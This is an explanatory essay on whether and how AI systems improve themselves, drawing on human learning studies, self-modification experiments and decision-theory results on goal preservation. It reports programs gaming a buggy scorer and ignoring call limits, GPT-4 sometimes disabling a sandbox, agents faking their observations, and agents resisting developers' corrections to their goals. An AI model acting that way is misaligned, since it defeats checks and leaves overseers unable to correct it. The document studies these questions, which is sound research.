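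Each method has a weakness. Earlier tests measure ability imperfectly, so some of the original difference between people may remain. Changes in the law mainly affect pupils who would have left school as soon as they could. The cut-off studies gave the largest estimates, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found none that followed the children into adulthood. Those studies also found larger gains on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points).

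The gains can last a long time. In the studies of legal changes, the estimated effect was 1.7 IQ points per year of schooling at age 18 and 2.4 at age 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the studies that used earlier test scores, the estimate fell from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that education may lead people into more complex jobs, which then help to maintain the gains. They knew of no study that had tested whether the extra IQ points themselves improve people's work or health. This gap is important for the instrumental argument because higher scores are useful only if they help people achieve something else.

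It is also unclear whether schooling raises general ability. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this pattern *g*. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (2015), Ritchie, Bates and Deary studied 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and took ten varied tests at 70. Those with more education did better than their earlier scores would predict, but the results fitted direct effects on particular skills rather than an increase in *g*.

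Other evidence is mixed. *Contribution of IQ in young adulthood to the associations of education* reports that education accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variation in older people's general ability, and 3.6 per cent after adjusting for earlier IQ. This doesn't rule out the explanation that Ritchie and colleagues favour, because schooling that improves enough separate skills will also raise a general score based on them. *Education Does Not Affect Cognitive Decline in Aging* also suggests that education is linked to particular kinds of learning, since its association with general knowledge was about twice as strong as its association with visuospatial ability and almost three times as strong as that with memory for events.

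Brain-training programs are meant to improve general thinking ability. Owen and colleagues (2010) tested this idea on 11,430 adults in *Putting Brain Training to the Test*. For six weeks, one group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider range of tasks involving memory, attention and mathematics, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions online. The trained groups got better at every task they practised. They showed no general improvement on tests they hadn't practised, even when those tests required closely related abilities.

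The ACTIVE trial lasted much longer. Ball and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of Cognitive Training Interventions With Older Adults*, randomly assigned 2,832 people aged 65 and over to ten sessions of training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to no training. Immediately afterwards, 26 per cent of the memory group, 74 per cent of the reasoning group and 87 per cent of the speed group had clearly improved at what they had practised, but the benefits did not carry over to the other abilities. *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial* (Rebok and colleagues, 2014) reports that the reasoning and speed groups still had an advantage in the skills they had trained after ten years. All three trained groups also reported less difficulty with everyday tasks, but this is weaker evidence because people who know they have had training may judge themselves more favourably.

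If training mostly improves particular skills, people have to guess which ones they will need. Fluent Portuguese, for example, is much more useful to someone who moves to Lisbon than to someone who never leaves Ohio. Literacy and arithmetic help with a wider range of goals, which may be why nearly every school teaches them. The evidence from humans is therefore stronger for the claim that people have reason to learn skills that serve their goals than for the claim that they can make themselves better at everything. This limit may not apply to software, since a program might be able to change the mechanisms behind its abilities, while people can only train theirs.

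### Learning for other reasons, and not learning

People often learn things they have no use for. Rawls's "Aristotelian Principle" is that people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more developed or complex. He expects someone who can play both checkers and chess to prefer chess. A retired engineer who takes up ancient Greek has few years to profit from it, so under Ben-Porath's model she has little reason to start, but she may enjoy it. Her choice is rational, but it isn't evidence that learning is an instrumental goal.

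Custom and law explain much of the rest. Children go to school because their parents send them and the state requires it, and many go on to university because the people around them do. The Norwegian boys stayed in school two more years because parliament changed the law. Their higher scores are good evidence that schooling worked, but not of what the boys wanted.

People also neglect improvements that they say they want. In *MOOC Completion and Retention in the Context of Student Intent* (2014), Justin Reich surveyed students on nine of Harvard's free online courses. Only 22 per cent of those who said they intended to complete the course earned a certificate. Some of the others may have sensibly decided that the course wasn't worth their time, but that explanation works less well for American gym members. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) found that members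 on a monthly contract of more than $70 went about four times a month and paid over $17 a visit, although they could have bought passes at $10 a visit. Many had apparently expected to exercise more than they did. An agent that reliably acts on its own best judgement wouldn't have this problem, so these human failures are poor evidence that it would neglect to improve itself.

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and cited the human self-improvement industry, which he valued at $8 billion, as an example. He used the comparison with humans to support his view that trying to prevent AI systems from improving themselves is hopeless.

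The figure shows that many people will pay for the prospect of becoming better, but not that they do become better. Someone may buy a new self-help book every year because the last one didn't work. The figure also doesn't show why people buy. Some want a promotion, while others want to feel better about themselves, which is a goal of its own and one that a chess robot need not share. Education would have been a stronger example, since American schools and universities alone were spending about a trillion dollars a year at the time. But that spending reflects custom, law and the enjoyment of learning as well as plans for the future, and the first three would not give an AI system a reason to rewrite its code.

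### Education that changes what people want

Education can also change the goals that gave someone a reason to pursue it. Suppose an accountant takes a music course so that she can entertain clients, but falls in love with composing and leaves her job. The course made her a better musician, and she may now be very glad she took it, but it turned out badly by the standard she had when she enrolled.

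In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often can't evaluate such choices in advance. She imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. This person's friends have all become vampires and say they love their new lives, but that no human can understand what it is like. The person can't tell how much she would value that life without having lived it, and becoming a vampire would also change her preferences. Her friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the choice, because they are judging by the preferences they acquired when they changed. Paul thinks having a first child is a real choice of this kind.

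Calculating expected utility requires a value for each outcome and a set of preferences that determines those values. In Paul's cases, both are hard to find because the person doesn't know what the outcome would be like and must decide whether her present or future preferences should count. Paul suggests that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life and the new preferences would be like. This reason for changing oneself is very different from the chess robot's, which is to better achieve the goal it already has.

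Becker and Mulligan (1997) argue in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* that schooling can make people more patient by directing their attention to the future. A student who finds a four-year degree barely worthwhile when she enrols might find it obviously worthwhile by the time she graduates, partly because the degree has made her care more about later years.

Bostrom offers several explanations of why people accept changes in their goals. They often don't know exactly what their goals are, so some apparent changes may be discoveries of goals they already had. A person who decides to have a child may predict that she will come to love the child for its own sake, even if she doesn't particularly like children now. She might already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or she might want the experience of being a parent and accept the change in her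 values as a necessary part of it.

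## What a software system can change in itself

A program with access to its own files can change its own parts directly. If a theorem prover keeps running out of memory, it can move to a machine with more. If its search routine is slow, it can rewrite the routine. People change their thinking indirectly, by studying, sleeping and practising, which can lead to lasting changes in the brain. The adults in Owen and colleagues' brain-training study, for example, practised memory tasks for six weeks because they had no direct way to increase their memory.

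### Advantages of running on a computer

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys what a mind would gain from being software. Speed is the simplest gain. A mind that thinks 10 per cent faster than an otherwise equal rival gets more than an extra month of thinking every year. A program can move to a faster processor and keep its skills and memories, while people can't replace their neurons with faster ones.

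Adding processors is less dependable than getting faster ones, because some steps have to wait for others. If a program can split a fraction $f$ of its work among $n$ processors, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

A prover that can split 90 per cent of its work among processors would run about nine times as fast on a hundred processors as on one, and never more than ten times as fast, however many it had. Sotala notes that the extra processors might still let it tackle a larger problem in the same time.

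Better algorithms can improve a program's performance more than faster hardware does. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43-million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Human researchers found those algorithms, but a program could adopt one it read about in a paper. It would benefit as soon as it replaced its old routine, whereas a person who reads about a better way to memorise names still has to practise it.

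Copying makes such changes safer to try than surgery on a human brain, which can't be tested on a copy of the patient or undone from a backup. The chess robot considered a rewrite that would probably win it 500 more games but had a one-in-ten chance of ruining its play for good. If the robot can install the rewrite on a copy, it can watch the copy play and delete it if it loses. Sotala imagines a digital mind making thousands or even millions of copies, each with a different modification, and testing them over a long period in case some effects take time to appear. A backup gives some protection against faults the tests miss, as long as something notices the fault and can still restore the old version.

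If a digital mind can isolate a skill as a separate module, Sotala points out, it can also share that module with every other mind that has a use for it, whereas nurses who need a new technique must each learn it. Copying a whole mind requires only the hardware to run the copy, while a child takes two or three decades to become a productive worker.

Some of Sotala's suggestions are more speculative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has proposed a "codic cortex" that would recognise when two differently written programs do the same thing, much as the human visual system recognises a blue object as blue in yellow or red light. A mind that could add this sense to itself might notice faults in its own code at a glance.

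In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it and so produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents who got better at conceiving children would not have more intelligent ones. Simulating a human brain has a similar limit, because a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain would still produce an ordinary mind. Programming and machine learning are extendible, because programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

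Chalmers also considers enhancing human brains with drugs, surgery, genetic changes and implants. People who enhanced themselves might discover further enhancements. But he expects that the speed of biological processing, and perhaps the brain's architecture, would limit them as long as they relied on a biological core.

His argument shows that somebody could extend the method, but this might be the system's developers rather than the system itself. To reach superintelligence, he also needs what he calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepts that this thesis might be false. If a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain in the next system, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

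Some abilities are more likely than others to feed back in this way. Chalmers suggests programming as a plausible example, since a system that became a better programmer could write a system that programs even better. Becoming happier would not obviously help a system design happier systems.

### Obstacles to changing a neural network

Sotala acknowledged that most of these advantages depend on minds being easy to modify. He thought designers could make an AI system easy to understand, and that the system might even read its own design documents.

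Language models are harder to understand than hand-written programs because a training procedure sets their billions of weights. Reading every weight would not be enough for a model to identify which ones to change.

This leaves trial and error. Sotala says that if nobody can derive a mind's overall behaviour from the behaviour of its parts, self-improvement would be slower, although a system could still explore designs similar to its own. Each trial can also take a lot of computation. A prover can time a new search routine in seconds, but testing whether a new training method produces a better large language model may require training one, which can occupy thousands of processors for weeks.

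A system also needs access, and it may depend on its developers for the files, the processors and permission to use them. If a language model's scaffold provides no tool for reading the weights or starting a training run, the model can describe a better version of itself but can't build one.

Developers have had AI systems attempt improvements ranging from spending longer on a question to rewriting the code that trains new models.

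### More reasoning per question

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. More steps can improve the answer without any change to the weights. This is not self-improvement by the definition used here, because it makes no lasting change to the system, but it often takes fewer resources than other ways of getting better results from it.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured the gains for two models with 32 billion weights each. They used 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and controlled how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model spent on reasoning. If a model tried to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to its reasoning, and when it reached the limit, they made it answer. The stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, had these results:

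| Reasoning limit in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 per cent |
| 2,000 | 37.8 per cent |
| 4,000 | 46.5 per cent |
| 8,000 | 53.8 per cent |
| 12,000 | 55.8 per cent |
| 16,000 | 54.9 per cent |

Increasing the tokens from 500 to 4,000 added about 18 percentage points, while increasing them from 8,000 to 12,000 added only 2. The fall at the end is weak evidence of harm, since one problem in a set of 60 accounts for 1.7 points. The individual cases are more convincing. Zhou and colleagues read 80 in which the model had changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and in 54 of them it had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer. In one counting problem, the model correctly reached 220, then raised the possibility that it had overcounted and changed its answer to 198.

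The best reasoning length also varied with difficulty. On another set of mathematics problems, it was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest and 7,500 for the hardest. A system that always used 7,500 tokens would therefore reason for far too long on easy problems and might replace some correct answers with wrong ones.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model must count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect when it reasoned very little, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned for longer. When the distraction was computer code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. In their written reasoning, models tried to use every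 piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible when all of it is relevant.

With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70 per cent on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest. But the model set the length of these answers itself, so some may have been long because it was already going wrong. When the researchers asked for specific amounts of reasoning, R1's accuracy did not collapse in the same way. Claude Opus 4 got worse in both tests, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the decline. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so longer reasoning is harmful only in some circumstances.

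These failures bear on Skyrms's condition that an agent must trust its own process of thinking. An agent can't assume that another hour of thought is harmless if it might replace a good answer with a bad one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies more recent models and describes "early-exit" methods, which stop the reasoning when signals such as the model's confidence suggest more would not help. Zhou and colleagues found that repeated changes to the intermediate answer were the best single warning sign.

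In the experiments by Zhou and by Gema, the researchers chose the questions and marked the answers, and the models were unchanged afterwards. An agent deciding for itself how long to think about a new problem would have to do so without an answer key.

### Rewriting the scaffold

A program can also keep the same language model and change how it uses it. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration with GPT-4. The researchers began with a short program called an improver. Given a piece of code and a way to score it, the improver asked the language model for several better versions and returned the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code.

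To do this, they needed a score for improvers. Let $I$ be an improver, $L$ the language model, and $D$ a set of tasks, each with a scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$. The score is the average quality of the solutions the improver produces:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

Each round uses the latest improver to look for its own replacement:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

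The main task involved strings of ten binary digits. A hidden rule labelled each string according to whether certain digits included an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels were wrong. The code had to work out the labels of new strings. Over five runs with GPT-4, average performance on fresh examples rose during the first three rounds. Individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next, partly because an improver that is better at ordinary tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

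GPT-4 generated strategies such as keeping several of the best attempts and developing each further, or breaking a program into parts and improving one at a time. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers on five new tasks without changing it further, and it beat the original on all five. On a set of logic puzzles, the score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent, but on a problem about assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6 to 22.1.

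The same method usually failed with GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. Average performance fell, and only 12 per cent of its 25 runs improved performance by at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed changes that did little harm to a short solution but ruined the improver's longer code. The original improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, at 65 against 61 per cent, so a poor starting point doesn't explain the failure. A system can therefore do a task fairly well and still be bad at improving how it does the task.

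The researchers set the aim and the number of rounds, and their scoring function determined which changes to keep. This function was sometimes unreliable. A bug in an early version let a program score over 1,000 per cent for accuracy by returning its predictions in an unexpected format. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce limits on how often programs could call the language model, programs that ignored the limits did better, so the improver selected them.

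Zelikman and colleagues also checked how often the models disabled a sandbox, which restricts what generated code can do. GPT-4 did so in 0.42 per cent of 10,000 attempts and in 0.46 per cent when the code contained a warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In its code comments, GPT-4 typically gave efficiency as the reason. This is weak evidence that it was pursuing greater freedom, because its instructions were to improve a program and removing a restriction can look like an ordinary way to make code faster.

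The Self-Taught Optimizer used GPT-4 to improve its own scaffold, but GPT-4 itself stayed the same. The system could therefore make better use of GPT-4's ideas without improving the model's ability to generate them. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe its scaffolds were better than those that experts wrote by hand. Later systems have taken the approach further. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites a coding agent and keeps an archive of the versions.

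### Better algorithms and better use of hardware

Improving the software that runs or trains a model is a deeper change than improving the scaffold. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind coding agent of the same name that combines evolutionary search with code written by Gemini models.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps AlphaEvolve follows. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores the code. Language models propose changes, and the system runs each new version and sends it to the evaluator. Only the highest-ranked correct programs go into the database that the models use for their next proposals. The search also preserves some variety, for example in program length and complexity, so that it doesn't refine only one approach.

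Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the agent AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made that operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The company also says that optimising this kind of code used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

The difference between 23 per cent and 1 per cent is an example of Amdahl's law. The two figures imply that the operation had taken up only about 5 per cent of training time, so even making it instantaneous could not have saved more. A 1 per cent saving is still valuable when training is expensive. It would be worth $1 million on a training run that cost $100 million, and later runs that used the same operation could save money too.

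AlphaEvolve has also worked on the hardware and data centres that Google's AI systems use. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve's scheduling method recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve the Google AI that writes its own code* describes a change to an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips, which the chip designers checked before including in a future design. These are the company's own figures, but the gains are in systems that Google runs.

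People set the aim each time, which can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. Some details of what they wanted became clear only after they saw early results. The evaluator then scored each program, and human engineers made the final check on the chip.

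AlphaEvolve improved itself only indirectly. The models that found the faster operation kept the same weights, but with it Google could train later Gemini models more cheaply and use them in AlphaEvolve. Google would have to spend the savings on further training or research for AlphaEvolve to find better ideas, because cheaper training does not by itself make a model more capable.

AlphaEvolve sped up the code that trains Gemini without needing a goal of self-improvement. Researchers have used the same process to speed up encryption software that computes with data without decrypting it. The evaluator rewards faster code in both cases, and nothing in the process gives AlphaEvolve a reason to prefer Gemini's training code.

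### Changing the weights

A model can change its weights without understanding them if a training procedure can make the changes. One such procedure is fine-tuning, which trains an existing network further on new examples. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write the examples for its own fine-tuning, a method they called SEAL.

The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which might be a list of facts that follow from the passage. A standard training procedure then adjusts the model's weights using the self-edit. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, which tests whether the information is now stored in the weights. To teach the model to write better self-edits, the researchers have it write several, try each one, and train the model on those that led to good results.

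A version of the language model Qwen with 7 billion weights answered 33.5 per cent of the questions correctly after fine-tuning on the passages alone. Adding material that the model had written before it practised writing self-edits raised this to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of practice, the score was 47.0 per cent, slightly better than the 46.3 per cent achieved with material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

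A serious weakness of the method is that the model gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as the researchers applied one self-edit after another. This problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, happens because a network uses many of the same weights for different things, so an adjustment that stores one fact can damage others. By contrast, a chess program that keeps its openings and endgames in separate files can rewrite one without changing the other. Restoring a backup of the network would bring back what it had forgotten but erase what it had learned since.

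The reward contributed to the problem, because it measured only how well the model answered questions about the new passage. An agent whose goal was to perform well over many tasks would have to test itself on old material too, which would make each change take longer. Testing a single self-edit already took 30 to 45 seconds, because the system had to fine-tune the model and then question it.

Zweiger and colleagues chose the passages and the reward, and used questions with known answers to determine which self-edits were good. But the network that proposed the changes got better at proposing them, unlike GPT-4 in the Self-Taught Optimizer. SEAL is therefore closer to recursive self-improvement, although the training procedure stayed fixed and the researchers ran it for only two rounds.

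### Faster training for successors

An AI system can also improve the code that trains new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company runs on each model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. It rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and tries again. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the original, because Claude could otherwise shorten the training simply by leaving some of it out.

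In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The comparison between models is more informative than the figure of 52. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a speed-up in real training. Gains can be much smaller when a system works on code that a company already uses to train its largest models. AlphaEvolve, for example, reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The two results don't show that Claude is better than AlphaEvolve at this work, because the two systems had different code to improve.

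Anthropic set the goal and the measure of success in advance. The code in the test trained a separate small model and Claude's own weights stayed the same, so Claude did not improve itself. The rise from 3 to 52 also does not show one system improving through its own efforts, because Anthropic trained the newer model, with some help from earlier versions of Claude, which by then were writing much of the company's code.

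If developers use faster training code to build a successor, they could test more ideas with the same processors or train a larger model in the same time. The parts of the work that had not sped up would then limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law describes for computers. Anthropic reports, for example, that human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

Faster code would work just as well for training a successor with different goals, but an agent with its own goals would gain nothing from training such a successor.

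## Keeping the same goals through a self-modification

A change that makes an agent more capable can still be bad by the agent's own standards if it also changes what the agent wants. Tegmark asks whether anyone would choose a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill the people they love. The patient might be delighted with the implant afterwards, but has to decide while still wanting those people to live. The higher IQ would make the outcome worse, because it would help the patient kill them.

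The same reasoning applies to harmless goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI system that makes paperclips and considers making thumbtacks instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would probably keep the paperclip goal. Bostrom limits the argument to final goals. The same system might still switch from buying wire to making its own once it learned that this would produce more paperclips.

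An agent's reason to protect its goals is instrumental, so other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 5,000 of its next 10,000 games, and a rewrite would raise that to 5,500 if the robot kept its goal. If the rewrite instead left it caring only about making pretty patterns with the pieces, it would win 1,000. The robot should go ahead if the chance of this is below one in nine. If the chance were one in five, it could expect only 4,600 wins and should stay as it is. The size of this risk is central to the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that an AI system would refuse to improve itself.

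### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues put the argument for goal preservation into mathematical form in 2016 and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way. They imagine a generally intelligent program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Three kinds of agent would respond to this discovery differently:

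- A hedonistic agent values each future moment by whatever goals it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent values the future by its present goals, but assumes that it will go on behaving as it does now.
- A realistic agent values the future by its present goals and foresees how the change would affect its behaviour.

Suppose the program has ten games left, expects to win five, and values each win at 1. If it typed the command, it would no longer have any reason to play well, and it would lose all ten.

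| Kind of agent | Value it expects if it keeps its goal | Value it expects if it types the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

In symbols, let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at the present step $t$, and $u_{k+1}$ the one it will have after its choice at a later step $k$. Each function scores the history up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The three agents then value an action as follows:

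$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}\Big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t\Big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{changed}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The label "same" means that the agent averages over futures in which it keeps its present way of choosing actions, and "changed" means that it averages over futures in which its modified self chooses them. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to give itself a utility function that always returns 1. This result holds whether or not the agent foresees its changed behaviour, because the agent would be satisfied with that behaviour anyway.

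The ignorant agent has no wish to change its goal but sees no harm in doing so. It might damage its own circuits by accident for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues say that such agents typically result when designers assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself. Alexei, the video-game player in Demski and Garrabrant's illustration, assumes that his actions can never affect his own brain.

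This ignorance also removes much of the reason for self-improvement. Suppose the chess program could install a better search routine that would raise its expected wins from 5 to 5.5. An ignorant agent, unlike a realistic one, would see no value in the new routine because it assumes it will keep choosing the same moves. Seeing the benefit of a better way of choosing therefore takes the same foresight as seeing the harm in a changed goal.

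According to the main theorem, if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version of itself that it adopts will also choose perfectly by the original goal. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose an agent that has chosen perfectly so far is considering a new way of choosing that would go wrong after one possible observation. Its present way of choosing would do better after that observation and at least as well after all the others. Adopting the new way therefore can't be the best choice, so an agent that chooses perfectly won't adopt it.

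The guarantee covers only situations that the agent can actually reach. The chess program might adopt a version of itself that would play terribly from some position, if its own moves never lead there. Within that limit, the theorem applies to every strategy that is best by the realistic standard. This makes it stronger than a theorem Hibbard proved in 2012, which showed only that at least one of the best strategies leaves the agent unmodified. Ignorant agents also have such a strategy, but they may instead follow a harmful one that looks just as good to them.

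Designers would therefore not need to penalise self-modification to prevent the harmful kind, or to word a ban that stops dangerous changes but permits useful ones. For example, a realistic agent would be free to adopt code that made the same decisions with less computation.

However, the theorem assumes an agent that already chooses perfectly, so the guarantee of safety applies to an agent with little to gain from modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. An agent whose judgement could improve makes mistakes, and it might make one when evaluating a modification.

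### Protecting a goal from evidence and from people

An agent can keep its utility function and still tamper with the information the function uses. Everitt and colleagues note that the chess program might reprogram the board to report wins that never happened, and their theorem doesn't rule this out.

Ring and Orseau examined this kind of cheating in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave four idealised agents access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. An agent whose goal is to observe a particular result fakes that result, and an agent that tries to predict its observations makes them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has reason to avoid relying on the box, because it learns little from observations it made up.

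Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement was a program that took the same action at every step. With the delusion box supplying the maximum reward, the reward-seeking agent had the same best strategy as an agent whose sole purpose was to keep its original code, because it could gain no more reward but could lose what it had if its code changed. These results concern ideal agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau present many of them as informal arguments rather than proofs.

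Miller and colleagues deny that this sort of cheating is an exception to goal preservation. They say that if a system neglects its supposed goal and directly raises the number in the memory unit that measures its progress, then raising that number was its goal all along. On this reading, the reward-seeking agent keeps its goal, and its designers were wrong about what that goal was.

A realistic agent also protects its goals from its developers. Suppose they forgot to exclude wins by cheating from the chess program's utility function and now want to correct it. The program would expect the correction to lead to fewer wins as it currently counts them, so it would have reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues accept this as a drawback of the agents they call safe in their theorem. They use "safe" to mean faithful to the original utility function, which is reassuring only if the developers specified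 that function correctly.

Two further drawbacks affect how an agent learns. Developers might design an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want, but a realistic agent would have reason to stop these changes. This problem doesn't arise if the agent's goal is to do what people want and learning changes only its beliefs about what that is. Developers might also make an agent occasionally try random actions so that it can correct false beliefs about the world. The agent will usually expect worse results from random actions, so it may modify itself to stop exploring and never discover that its beliefs were wrong.

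### Agents that make small mistakes

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens to the theorem when an agent is slightly less than perfect. As in the original model, the agent gains between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts each further step by $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the most it can ever look forward to is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. At the start, the agent's choice, including its choice of successor, may fall short of the best possible by up to $\varepsilon$, measured in total discounted value. By step $t$, the worst-case expected loss from that point onwards is

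$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss is 0.01 at step 1 and about 1.75 at step 50. From step 67 onward it is 10, which is everything the agent could still have gained.

The loss can grow like this because the agent heavily discounts the distant future. At step 1, it values a unit gained at step 50 at only $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.0057. If it then adopts a successor that will lose 1.75 units from step 50 onwards, that loss is worth only 0.01 to it at step 1, which is within its margin of error. A single careless choice of successor can therefore be enough to cause a loss this large.

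An agent that can't modify itself doesn't face this danger in the model. If its choices are always within 0.01 of the best, that will still be true at step 50. Self-modification lets a fairly careful agent replace itself with a much less careful one, as long as the consequences come late enough.

Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With the same $\varepsilon$, the agent could lose everything by step 9 if $\gamma$ is 0.5, but not until step 918 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Tětek and colleagues leave agents without discounting to future work, but the same reasoning suggests an agent that cared equally about every step of a finite task could never expect to lose more than $\varepsilon$. However, such an agent would have to plan the whole task in detail, which might make its initial error larger.

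The agent discounts the future, so it counts even the worst case as a loss of only 0.01 and has little reason to prevent it. The loss still matters to people who want the system to work well for a long time. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may include discounting because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, not because they care less about it.

Errors of knowledge have different effects. The table compares the most an agent can lose from each of three kinds of error, again with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the most by which the agent can misjudge the value of any step, if the error is in its goals, or the probability of what it will observe next, if the error is in its beliefs.

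| Source of the loss | Step 1 | Step 50 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing slightly worse than the best | 0.01 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Slightly wrong goals | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Wrong beliefs can do more damage at first, but the damage doesn't grow. An agent that chooses perfectly by slightly wrong goals will also choose its successors by those goals. Suppose a chess robot overvalues draws by 0.01. It would refuse to become a robot that overvalues them by 0.02, because by its current goals the new robot would give up too many wins for draws. The original error stays, but the agent has no reason to make it worse. The same applies to an agent that has slightly wrong beliefs or discounts the future a little too heavily.

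This protection depends on the agent choosing perfectly. Tětek and colleagues show that if an agent has slightly wrong knowledge and also makes slightly imperfect choices, its losses can again grow exponentially. Every real agent makes some imperfect choices, so Everitt's guarantee doesn't carry over to real systems without further safeguards.

A worst-case bound is an upper limit on the loss of any agent that fits the assumptions. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent could come close to the bound, but they don't claim that every agent would. In the worst case, the whole error falls where the agent is least likely to notice it. A typical agent's mistakes might often be harmless, or might be spread evenly over the near and distant future. Estimating the usual loss would require a model of how often agents make mistakes of different sizes.

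The bound also limits only the average loss over everything the agent might observe. With the same figures, an agent could adopt a successor that would lose everything from the second step onwards if it made one particular observation at the first step. If that observation had a one in a thousand chance, the expected loss would be only 0.009.

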